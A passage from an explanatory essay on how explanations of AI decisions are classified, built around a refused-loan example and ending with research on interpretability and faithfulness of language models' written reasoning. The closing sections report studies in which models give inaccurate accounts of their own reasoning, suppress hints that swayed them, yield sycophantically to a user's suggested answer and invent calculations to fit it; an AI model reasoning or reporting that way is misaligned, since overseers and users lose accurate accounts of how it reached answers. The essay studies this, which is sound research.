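| Dependence under intervention | would change the explanandum if someone changed it | With savings, the applicant would get the loan |

The high-probability example shows why that account didn't last. It makes the refusal likely without mentioning anything about the applicant. In 1971 Wesley Salmon replaced it with statistical relevance. Within a population A, a factor C is relevant to an event B if

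P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

The lack of savings is relevant because it raises the probability of refusal from 7/8 to 1. Among people without savings, income does not change that probability, so this account excludes income, just as it excludes the pills once we know that the person is a man.

Salmon later decided that probabilities alone were not enough, because different causal structures can produce the same probabilities. Suppose the bank's file also records home ownership, which the formula ignores, and that applicants own a home exactly when they have savings. Not owning a home then raises the probability of refusal from 7/8 to 1, just as having no savings does. Woodward's account separates the two factors, because changing the entry for savings makes the bank approve, while changing the entry for home ownership has no effect.

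Unification deals with the irrelevant income differently. On this account, a better explanation covers more cases with fewer premises, so "no savings", which covers four kinds of refused applicant, is better than "steady income and no savings", which covers two. Räz (2024) notes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that decades of philosophical work have produced no theory of scientific explanation that everyone accepts.

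### The proposal

Before Cabitza and colleagues, Durán (2021), in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, used explanans, explanandum and explanatory relation to describe scientific explanations of AI systems, without taking sides between theories of explanation. Cabitza and colleagues add a plan for classifying explanations by these three parts and judging their quality.

The plural "explanantia" is sensible, because our applicant's Shapley value of 2 for income explains very little by itself. An explanation also needs the reference from which that value is measured and the other facts in the file, and explaining a refusal also requires the threshold of 3.

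Cabitza and colleagues propose a typology based on the explanandum. They also mention two other possible typologies, one based on how the explanantia are presented and one on how they relate to the explanandum. In the loan example, a typology by explanandum would separate "why did the bank refuse me?" from "how does the bank decide?" Schwalbe and Finzel use the word "explanandum" more broadly, to cover both. A typology by presentation would separate a bar chart of Shapley values from a sentence with the same content. A typology by relation would separate savings, which change the decision, from home ownership, which is only correlated with it.

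Starting with the explanandum makes sense because nobody can check whether income is related to a result in the right way without first knowing which result is being explained.

For quality, Cabitza and colleagues distinguish epistemological criteria from psychological (cognitive) ones and treat the two perspectives as complementary. Yao similarly separates whether an explanation is accurate from whether it helps someone understand. Physics teachers start with Newton's laws, which are only approximately right, because students can follow them. In the loan case, the equations for the four-neuron network are accurate, but most applicants couldn't use them. The explanation "We refused you because your income is unsteady" is easy to understand but false.

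The distinction also affects how researchers should test an explanation. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that experiments with people can show which explanation works best for a particular explainee, but that deciding what counts as an explanation takes conceptual and mathematical work. They are especially critical of explanations that researchers design to look right, such as a heatmap that highlights the part of a picture where a person would look. Such a heatmap may offer good reasons for a decision without showing the actual reasons. Similarly, if a bank tells our applicant that "people without savings often struggle to repay", it has justified a policy but hasn't shown that its formula uses savings.

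### The loan in three parts

Freiesleben and König also list candidates for each part. The explanandum may be the model's prediction, the real outcome that the model is meant to predict, or an element inside the model. The explanans may be the model's inputs, the real-world quantities behind those inputs, all or part of the training data, or elements inside the model. The relation may be an association or a causal link.

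The difference between a prediction and a real outcome matters for our applicant. Suppose again that the bank has one applicant of each kind, and that only the one it approves and ours would repay. Both have a steady income and a clean record, but only the approved applicant has savings. The lack of savings explains why the formula refuses our applicant. It can't explain a failure to repay, since our applicant would have repaid. A loan officer who reads "refused for lack of savings" as "likely to default for lack of savings" has wrongly switched the explanandum from the prediction to the real outcome.

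An input can also differ from the quantity it is supposed to record. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Anne, who believes that a bank refused her a loan because her salary is too low. In fact, two digits of her salary were swapped on the application. The number on the form, rather than her actual salary, explains the refusal, so a method that reports only "salary" would leave her with the wrong idea.

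An internal element can be the explanandum or part of the explanans. In the four-neuron version of the formula, the fourth neuron stays at zero because the applicant has no savings. The neuron's value is the explanandum in this explanation. That value also helps explain why the score is only 2, which makes it part of the explanans for the score.

Räz turns this observation into a notation. He classifies kinds of interpretability by the parts of machine learning on each side of an arrow: the system in the world (S), the data (D), the learned function (F), the model that computes it (M) and the procedure that trained it (O). A saliency map explains one output from the model:

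M → ŷ

An account of why a training procedure leads to a function that works on new data has the type

{M, O} → F

He compares this to the way mathematicians state a function's domain and range, which narrows down what the function can be without determining it.

The notation helps with the common argument that banks needn't disclose a model's inner workings because loan applicants don't care about them. Räz replies that applicants may not want those workings explained but may still need them in the explanans. Our applicant probably has no interest in the fourth neuron, but that neuron is why savings count for more when someone has an income, and the applicant might well want to know that before giving up a job.

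The relation is harder to identify from an explanation. In our example, the formula doesn't use home ownership, but the applicants who don't own a home are the same people as those without savings. Their average score is −0.5, compared with 0.5 over all applicants, so someone who learns only that our applicant doesn't own a home should lower their estimate of the score by a full point. A chart that shows "home ownership: −1" is correct if it describes this association but false if it describes what the formula does with home ownership, and the reader can't tell from the chart which is meant.

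According to Freiesleben and König, many disputes about how to sample inputs for an explanation are really disputes about the explanandum. Most methods query the model on altered inputs, and some of those inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, if everyone with savings has a steady income, the formula's score for someone with savings but no steady income shows how the formula behaves but doesn't describe any actual borrower. Such queries are useful for debugging the model. For most other purposes, Freiesleben and König think, people want to know how a model behaves on the kind of data it learned from.

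### Why 2 and not 0, why refused and not approved

These lists are still too coarse to distinguish the explanations that differed about savings. The Shapley values, the surrogate and the counterfactual all explain the model's output from its inputs. In Räz's notation, the Shapley values and the counterfactual have the same type. In all three cases, the link between inputs and output is causal in a modest sense, because changing an input changes the score.

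To tell them apart, we have to state the explanandum along with its contrast, meaning the alternative that the person has in mind.

| Explanation | Explanandum | Explanantia | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, all-zero reference | why the score is 2 and not 0 | the applicant's facts and the reference | average effect of adding each fact |
| Shapley values, average as reference | why the score is 2 and not 0.5 | the applicant's facts and the eight profiles | average effect of adding each fact |
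| Linear surrogate | how the score varies near the applicant | the applicant's profile, three neighbouring profiles and their scores | a linear function that fits all four |
| Counterfactual | why the bank refused and didn't approve | the missing savings | adding them reverses the decision |

Their answers about savings don't contradict each other, because each explanation has a different explanandum. One explains the gap between the applicant and a reference, which savings can't account for because neither has any. The other explains why this applicant was refused rather than approved, and savings do make that difference.

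Räz shows how a contrast narrows a question. "Why did this person get this prediction?" could cover the whole history of the model. "Why did they get 0 and not 1?" concerns the learned function. "Which inputs close to theirs would get a 1?" is narrower still, and a counterfactual answers it. He doesn't think every explanation needs a contrast, and mentions open questions about very simple models, such as a linear one with few variables. If the bank used such a model, it could answer our applicant's open question by printing the formula.

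People can also contrast what happened with a standard. Valentino and Freitas reproduce a list by Denis Hilton that matches types of contrast to types of cause. If someone asks why a thing happened instead of what ought to have happened, the answer is a moral or legal fault. If they compare it with the ideal, the answer is a design fault or a bug. Our applicant would have repaid, so they could ask why the bank refused them when an ideal lender would have approved. The answer is that the formula demands savings, which made no difference to who repaid. No attribution method gives this answer by itself, because it depends on real repayments as well as on the score.

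### The missing explainee

The triad leaves out the explainee and the purpose of an explanation. In 1980, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a similar complaint about theories of explanation. In a passage that Schuster and Boge quote, he says that explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, and that people request different things in different contexts.

Buchholz's taxonomy puts the purpose first. It sorts methods by what they explain (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder), why (the goal) and how (the instrument). His rule is that people ought to use an instrument if and only if it furthers their goal. He matches LIME to people who operate a system or make decisions with it, and counterfactuals to people affected by those decisions.

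Explanations that look alike can differ in topic. Two of Buchholz's examples are an image classifier that comes with sentences such as "this is a Western Grebe because this bird has a long white neck", and a self-driving car whose software reports that it is driving forward because there are no other cars in its lane. Both explanations are plain sentences for users, but the first describes visible features that distinguish one species from others, while the second comes from the parts of the scene that the driving system attended to. Buchholz therefore lists the relation between input and output as the topic of the first, and the system's internal state as the topic of the second.

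The stakeholder alone doesn't determine the explanation either. Buchholz imagines a loan applicant interested in machine learning who asks both why the bank refused her and how its system works inside. These questions are about different topics, so she needs two explanations.

The goal matters because a counterfactual can be good for one goal and bad for another. Buchholz reports Karimi and colleagues' argument that counterfactuals ignore causal relationships in the world where people have to act. Suppose our applicant can only build up savings by leaving the job for a severance payment. That gives S = 1 but also I = 0, for a score of 1 and another refusal. "You would have got the loan with savings" was true of the formula and would still have been a good basis for contesting the decision, but following it as advice would leave the applicant without the job or the loan.

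Yao divides explanations by what people want to change. His two axes are mechanistic or social, and particular or general, which gives four kinds.

A diagnostic explanation identifies what inside a model led to a particular output. Yao puts saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values in this category. An expectation explanation describes how a model behaves in general, so people know what to expect, for instance that the bank's formula refuses everyone without savings. An explication explanation makes an output understandable to a particular person. A role explanation concerns how society uses the model, such as whether a formula should decide on loans at all and who reviews its refusals.

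Yao compares XAI with the investigation of air crashes. The flight recorder shows the plane's state, but the final report also covers the pilots, the maintenance and the regulations, and it recommends changes. He would therefore call most current XAI methods "AI model diagnostics" to avoid giving them too much authority. He also insists that the kinds depend on each other, since an explication that doesn't match the model's mechanism would mislead the person it is meant to help.

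Some of his examples aren't explanations. The regulations and human review in his role category are ways of controlling a model, and the System Causability Scale, which he lists under explication, measures how understandable an explanation is. But the role category also contains a question that Freiesleben and König's list doesn't cover. Its explanandum is the bank's decision to use the formula, which isn't a prediction, a real outcome or an element of the model.

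A defender of the triad can reply that explainees and purposes matter because they select the explanandum. Freiesleben and König say that an explanation's purpose determines its explanandum, and Yao concludes that because stakeholders have different needs, people should clarify the explanandum. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal and an auditor who wants to check the bank's policy have different explananda, and once they have stated them, the triad is enough to describe the explanations they need.

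This reply works for three of Yao's four kinds, which differ in what they explain. Diagnostic explanations cover one refusal, expectation explanations cover the formula's general behaviour, and role explanations cover the bank's use of the formula. The reply doesn't work for explication, because two people can have the same explanandum and need different presentations. A loan officer and an applicant may both ask why the bank refused rather than approved, but only one of them may be able to read a chart. Cabitza and colleagues' possible typology by presentation could record this difference, but only someone who knows the reader could choose between the entries.

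An explanation's purpose can also affect the explanans while the explanandum stays the same. Freiesleben and König give the example of age in a counterfactual explanation. An explanation that helps someone get a loan next time should leave age out, because nobody can become younger. An explanation that helps them contest the decision should include it, because age discrimination may be the best ground for a complaint. Both explain why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it. Rewriting the first explanandum as "why the bank refused, given what this person can change" would only move the purpose into the wording. It seems better to record the explainee and the purpose alongside the three parts than to rely on everyone to write them into the explanandum.

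### Should the relation always be causal?

Amir-Hossein Karimi makes the strongest claim about the third part in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026). He argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the correct standard, the true causal model of the system.

He uses structural causal models. Such a model has an equation for each variable,

Vᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

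where Uᵢ stands for background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. It can answer observational questions (how often do people with savings repay?), interventional ones (how often would people repay if someone gave them savings?) and counterfactual ones (would this borrower have repaid with savings?).

The first two questions can have different answers. Suppose people with savings repay more often. The savings may help them through bad months, or a secure job may lead to both savings and repayment. Either explanation could fit the bank's records perfectly, but giving people savings would prevent defaults only if the savings themselves help.

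Karimi groups XAI methods under six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, which factors generate it, how a model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a decision, and why the decision would have differed with another input. He proves that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient to answer all six accurately and completely.

Karimi's result is weaker than it sounds. The true causal model suffices by definition, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as the one that model gives. The proof of necessity assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. This implies that anyone with the wrong model will get some question wrong, but not that each question needs a causal answer. For example, the two stories about savings and repayment imply the same distribution of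 data, so a bank can describe that distribution correctly without knowing which story is true.

Karimi denies that the argument is empty. He compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier in statistics. People almost never have that classifier, but they can use it to define how far their own fall short. This is a reasonable use for an ideal. He also accepts that associations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the right amount of causal knowledge depends on the stakeholder's goal. These concessions weaken his claim from "always causal" to something closer to "causal when people intend to act on it".

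Pluralists such as Schuster and Boge reject the stronger version. Their "strongly pluralist stance" is that a phenomenon can have several good explanations of different types, and the context decides which is preferable. We can explain a rainbow by deducing it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, or by following sunlight through raindrops. Schuster and Boge find similar variety in XAI. Some methods search for a short equation that reproduces what a network does. The equation may describe the network's capacity correctly even if the network computes its answers in another way.

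Räz also accepts structural, statistical and mathematical explanations that don't cite causes. The loan formula provides a simple mathematical explanation of a general fact about the bank, that nobody without savings ever gets a loan. Without savings the score is 2I − 3D, which can't exceed 2, and the bank approves at 3. Karimi could answer that the formula is itself the causal model of the score and that the arithmetic only works out what it implies. The two sides would then disagree only about what to call the explanation.

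Valentino and Freitas provide some evidence about the explanations people write. They annotated 50 explanations from a biology textbook and found that about 75% described processes or mechanisms, 71% described direct causal interactions, and 73% contained definitions, while only 8% mentioned probabilities or statistical relevance. Causes clearly matter but rarely appear alone, which fits their conclusion that causal and unifying explanations complement each other. However, a biology textbook may be a poor guide to explanations of software.

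A pluralist about kinds of explanation can still hold that the explanans always relates to the explanandum in the same way. Yao calls himself a pluralist, but he defines all four of his kinds by where someone could intervene, so each rests on Woodward's causal account. On this point he is closer to Karimi than to Räz. Freiesleben and König take a middle position. They allow explanations that point to associations, but say that people usually want a causal link, which is more valuable and harder to establish.

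How much harder it is to establish causes depends on whether the explanandum is a model's score or a default in the world. Schuster and Boge say that SHAP's altered inputs don't generally establish causal relations for the user, although they can suggest causes to test. This seems too cautious for the score of a model that we can query, because feeding in a changed file is already an intervention on the model. But it is right for defaults, because the bank would need an experiment or strong assumptions about what else affects repayment to find out whether savings prevent them. Karimi himself lists the obstacles to finding causes in data: hidden common causes, required sample sizes that grow exponentially with the number of variables, and sets of causal models that no amount of observation can tell apart.

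So a bank should have to give our applicant a causal explanation of the refusal, since it has the formula and can test any change in seconds. A regulator who suspects discrimination can reasonably start with an association, such as a higher refusal rate in one neighbourhood. The regulator then has to change the address in some files and run them through the formula again to find out whether it uses the address.

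## Taxonomies made for language models

The taxonomies so far were mostly built around models that return a label or a number. A language model returns text. It is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and it writes an answer by repeating that step. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer,

p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

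Suppose the bank gives our applicant's file to a language model, which writes a refusal letter of 200 tokens. A classifier would make one prediction, but writing the letter takes 200 predictions, each dependent on the tokens before it. An answer to the applicant's question, "why did you refuse me?", could explain the token "refuse" or the whole letter. If the letter mentions the missing savings before it announces the refusal, an attribution for "refuse" may assign most of the importance to that earlier sentence instead of the file.

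Explaining why a model wrote a word sometimes requires knowing which later words it was planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They had it complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and they influenced the words it wrote leading up to the rhyme. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

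A language model also does many tasks with the same weights. The bank's model could translate the letter or write a poem about it, so it is hard to imagine a global explanation that covers everything the model does. In practice, researchers explain how a model does one task.

The third difference is that a language model can explain in writing how it reached an answer, and the explanation may be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

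### Sorting by type of transformer

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to move information between positions in a text. An encoder-only model, such as BERT, processes a text in both directions and suits tasks like classification. A decoder-only model, such as GPT-4, generates text one token at a time, from left to right. An encoder-decoder model, such as T5, has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output, with cross-attention between them.

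Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, sort explanation methods by these three types, as do Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) in a later survey with the same main title. That survey's summary table lists 24 methods of eight kinds, distributed as follows:

| Kind of method | Encoder-only | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 2 | 2 | 2 |
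| Probing with a trained classifier | 2 | – | 2 |
| Probing without one | 2 | – | – |
| Attention-based | 2 | – | 2 |
| Analysis of in-context learning | – | 2 | – |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | – | 2 | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability | – | 2 | – |
| Self-explanation | – | – | 2 |

Probing tests whether a model's internal activations contain a piece of information, such as a word's part of speech. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps of a network's computation.

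Every filled cell contains exactly two methods, so the table can't show how common each combination is. The empty cells don't show that a combination is impossible either. Researchers can train a probe on the activations of a decoder-only model as easily as on those of BERT, and users can ask GPT-4 to explain its answers. Both cells are empty because of the choice of examples.

Three of the eight kinds fall on more than one branch. Feature attribution falls on all three, as expected, since it includes model-agnostic methods such as LIME. Palikhe and colleagues put LIME on the encoder-only branch because other researchers had used it to explain a version of BERT that detects fake news. That model is a classifier, so this part of the taxonomy is close to the older taxonomies. Like Guidotti and colleagues' black-box label, the branch shows which type of model a method has been used on, which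 may not be the only type it would work on.

Some methods depend on a model's architecture. A method that traces cross-attention from T5's decoder back to its encoder can't be used on GPT-4, which has no such connection. A developer who already has a T5 model can learn something from the branch for that architecture. But the models behind today's chatbots are nearly all decoder-only, so for most people the first level of the taxonomy puts every model they use in the same branch.

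Other models have no branch. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, note that state-space models and linear recurrent networks, two alternatives to the transformer, are becoming more popular. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tests twelve models that write out their reasoning, including one that combines a transformer with Mamba, a state-space design. Yang and colleagues also cover image and video generators, many of which start from noise and remove it step by step. A survey of language models can reasonably leave these generators out, but adding them would take a new first-level branch for each way of building a generator.

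The table has no methods for training-data attribution either. This omission is more serious, because any of the three types could have learned its answer from a particular document.

In an older survey, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sort explanation methods by training paradigm. Developers either fine-tune a general model (train it further) on labelled examples of a single task, or give a large model instructions or examples in a prompt. This division reflects how people used language models at the time, and it separates different questions, such as which words made a fine-tuned classifier output "fake" and how an example in the prompt changed an answer. However, the same model can fall under both paradigms, as when a bank fine-tunes a model on its old letters and then prompts it with a new file. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning that rewards them for reasoning at length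 before they answer, which neither paradigm describes well.

### Input tokens, training data and components

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort by what does the explaining, which in terms of Cabitza and colleagues' triad is the explanans. Given a model's output f(x), an attribution method assigns scores to one of three things:

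feature attribution: φᵢ(x), the influence of input feature i

data attribution: ψⱼ(x), the influence of training example j

component attribution: γₖ(x), the influence of internal component k

For a language model, the features are usually the tokens of the prompt. The components may be neurons, whole layers, or circuits (connected parts of the network that together perform a task).

To illustrate data attribution with the refused loan, suppose the bank estimates the applicant's chance of repaying from four similar past borrowers, two of whom repaid. The estimate is 2/4, or 50%. Removing one of the two who defaulted raises it to 2/3, or about 67%. That borrower's score is 50 − 67 = −17 percentage points.

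For component attribution, we can use the version of the loan formula with four hidden neurons. Our applicant's 2 points all come from the first neuron, which responds to income. Switching that neuron off lowers the score to 0, while switching off any of the others changes nothing, so the neurons' attribution scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0. We can also copy a value from another run, which researchers call activation patching. The fourth neuron, which detects income and savings together, has the value 1 for the applicant who gets the loan. If we put that value into our applicant's run, the score rises from 2 to 4 and the bank approves the loan.

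Zhang and colleagues find that the same few techniques recur in all three columns.

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove one thing | Occlusion | leave-one-out retraining | causal tracing |
| Average over all groups | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Add up effects along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | attribution path patching |
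| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The rows are what Speith calls functioning, so this scheme has two separate dimensions, whereas the transformer taxonomy is a tree. This scheme also makes gaps easy to see. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that second-order gradients, which measure how slopes change, are common in data attribution but not in component attribution.

Similar techniques can require very different amounts of computation. Removing a word from the prompt takes one more run of the model, but removing a training example and measuring the effect exactly means training the model again. Influence functions avoid retraining by approximating the effect from gradients, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Averaging over all groups of features is already impractical for a few dozen features and is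 infeasible for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

This division is more robust than the one by architecture because every trained model has inputs, training data and internal parts, whether or not it is a transformer. It also groups methods by the question they can answer. If a bank's model writes letters that repeat a phrase from someone else's contract, the bank needs data attribution to find the source, because analyzing the prompt won't reveal it. Zhang and colleagues add that the three can complement each other, since feature attribution may miss that a model relies on sensitive information while component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

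Yang and colleagues use nearly the same division. Their chapter on explainability covers raw input features, the knowledge inside a model, and the role of samples. They count both training data and the examples in a prompt as samples. By Zhang and colleagues' definitions, the examples in a prompt would be input features, since the model receives them when it answers and its weights don't change. If the bank pastes ten old decisions into the prompt, a method that scores each of them could be classified either way. I would follow Zhang and colleagues, because the bank can delete a bad example from a prompt in seconds but can't easily remove it from what the model has learned.

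The scheme covers only methods that assign scores, so it excludes counterfactuals and written explanations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some methods use none of the techniques it lists. They also point out that the usual split between model-agnostic and model-specific methods doesn't work for all three columns, since component attribution is always model-specific.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

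The best-known example of mechanistic interpretability is probably a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

Studying single neurons is a poor way to find the answer, because most of them have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the original but uses 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. These features are internal components, unlike the input features of the loan model. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers added error terms to correct the replacement's errors on this sentence and took the original model's attention patterns as given.

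They then drew an attribution graph, with features as nodes and their effects on each other as arrows. After they removed the weak connections and grouped related features, the graph showed two routes that together led to "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated features that push the model towards saying a capital.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

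For the most convincing test, the researchers first ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. If the model had only memorised "Dallas, so Austin", replacing the Texas features shouldn't have produced California's capital. This is the same kind of test as copying the fourth neuron's value into our applicant's run.

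The model reasons in two steps, but memory also plays some part, because the graph has direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The method doesn't explain why attention goes where it does. Anthropic reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits even for prompts of tens of words, so a 200-token letter would take much more work.

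### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose four criteria that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, which turns text into probabilities for the next token. It excludes the rest of the system, which is the software that picks a token, calls other tools or feeds the output back in. An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist in the model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a counterexample in which a pen falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the steps from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. "The rod expanded because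 metals expand when heated" cites a law but doesn't give the mechanism, which is that the heated atoms vibrate harder and move apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation falsifiable if it makes testable predictions.

The account of the Dallas example is model-level because it explains why "Austin" is the likely next token. It is falsifiable because it predicted that the model would name a different capital after the swap, and the model could have kept answering "Austin".

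It is harder to decide whether the explanation is ontic. The features come from the replacement model, so a feature labelled "Texas" might be a convenient fiction. The swap is good evidence against that because it changed the original model's activations and produced the predicted answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a general argument of this kind from the philosophy of science. If an explanation keeps predicting what happens at each layer, it would be a miracle if the things it mentions did not exist in some form. One successful swap provides a small amount of such evidence.

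On a strict reading, the Dallas account fails the causal-mechanistic criterion because its error terms leave gaps, it doesn't explain attention, and the researchers removed the weaker connections. Treating the criterion as a matter of degree seems more sensible. Otherwise hardly any explanation of a large network would pass, and the Dallas account still covers far more of the causal chain than a heatmap of important words does.

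Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, which is roughly what Guidotti and colleagues call fidelity. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. For example, saying that Claude adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is behaviourally faithful, because that method also gives 95, but it is not explanatorily faithful, because Claude uses different steps.

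Meeting the four criteria doesn't make an explanation correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two published explanations of how the same model performs an algorithmic task. Both seemed valid, but they describe incompatible mechanisms. The criteria define a field of research, but researchers still need other ways to choose between explanations, such as simplicity or success on new data.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present mechanistic interpretability as a third category, alongside models that are interpretable by design and post-hoc methods. They think post-hoc methods produce stories that happen to fit a model's behaviour, whereas mechanistic researchers uncover structure that is already there. The two approaches differ in ambition, but both explain a model after training. The researchers in the Dallas example explained a finished model without retraining it, which is post-hoc by the usual definition.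 Palikhe and colleagues also label both of the mechanistic methods they cover as post-hoc.

### Where written reasoning belongs

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the bank's model writes "steady income, but no savings, so the risk is too high" and then refuses the loan, the text seems to explain the decision without any explanation method.

None of the usual stage labels fits a language model's written reasoning well. "Ante-hoc" is wrong because the model that writes the reasoning is as opaque as before, and "post-hoc" is awkward because the text comes from the model itself and can affect the answer. Schwalbe and Finzel's label "self-explaining" is the closest, but it applies whether or not the explanation is true.

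Some of the confusion arises because "post-hoc" has two meanings. In most taxonomies it means after training, but researchers who study written reasoning use it to mean after the answer is chosen. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps a model constructs to rationalise an answer it has already chosen. It distinguishes this from spurious chains, whose steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer.

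*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily cause its answer just because it comes first in the text. The paper tests this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer immediately. If the bank's model refuses the loan just as firmly after "steady income" as after the whole argument, the rest of the argument probably didn't affect the decision. Even so, the paper adds, reasoning that comes after the decision can still be faithful, just as a judge who decides quickly may later write down the true grounds.

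Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't count reading a model's written reasoning as mechanistic interpretability because it is a system-level explanation. The reasoning comes from many runs of the network, with software that picks a token after each run. In a footnote, they also call self-explanation a form of post-hoc interpretability and suggest thinking of it as "epiphenomenal", a by-product that doesn't describe the process behind the answer. Whether self-explanation is epiphenomenal is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

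### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Young tested how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that influenced its answer. He gave twelve models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a general knowledge test and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in metadata, for a total of 41,832 runs. He measured the rate of acknowledgment over the 10,276 runs in which a hint influenced the answer.

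The rates at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which appeal to what the user thinks, 53.9% of the time, but "consistency" hints only 35.5%. Training method and model family predicted a model's acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

A rough keyword count found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models recognise the hint and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. The final answers may also omit it simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who sees only the letter gets a much less honest account than a bank employee who can read the reasoning.

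The exact percentages depend partly on how cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for sycophancy hints the agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance. A five-point gap between two models may therefore not be real, though a fifty-point gap surely is.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary questions, because planted hints are artificial. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The researchers suspect a bias towards "yes" or "no". The rate of these contradictions reached 13% for some commercial models but was 0.37% for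 DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates are low, but the test detects only bias strong enough to produce a contradiction.

Lindsey and colleagues could look inside the model instead. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the attribution graph showed that it had divided the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model found 8 whatever the person suggested. So the same model can write faithful reasoning for one problem and invented reasoning for another, and the two texts look alike.

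In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to how researchers interpret tests with hints. They argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without misdescribing what happened in the network, because every explanation in words leaves out most of what happens there.

The study tested three fairly small models on three sets of questions with three kinds of hint. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the reasoning texts were unfaithful in every combination. One further test replaced each of these unfaithful texts with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and hint. Another made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For one of the models, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases that could be tested. So the reasoning often contributes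 to the answer, and "epiphenomenal" is too strong as a general description.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to the same question. If n of them switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance of seeing at least one mention among k is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

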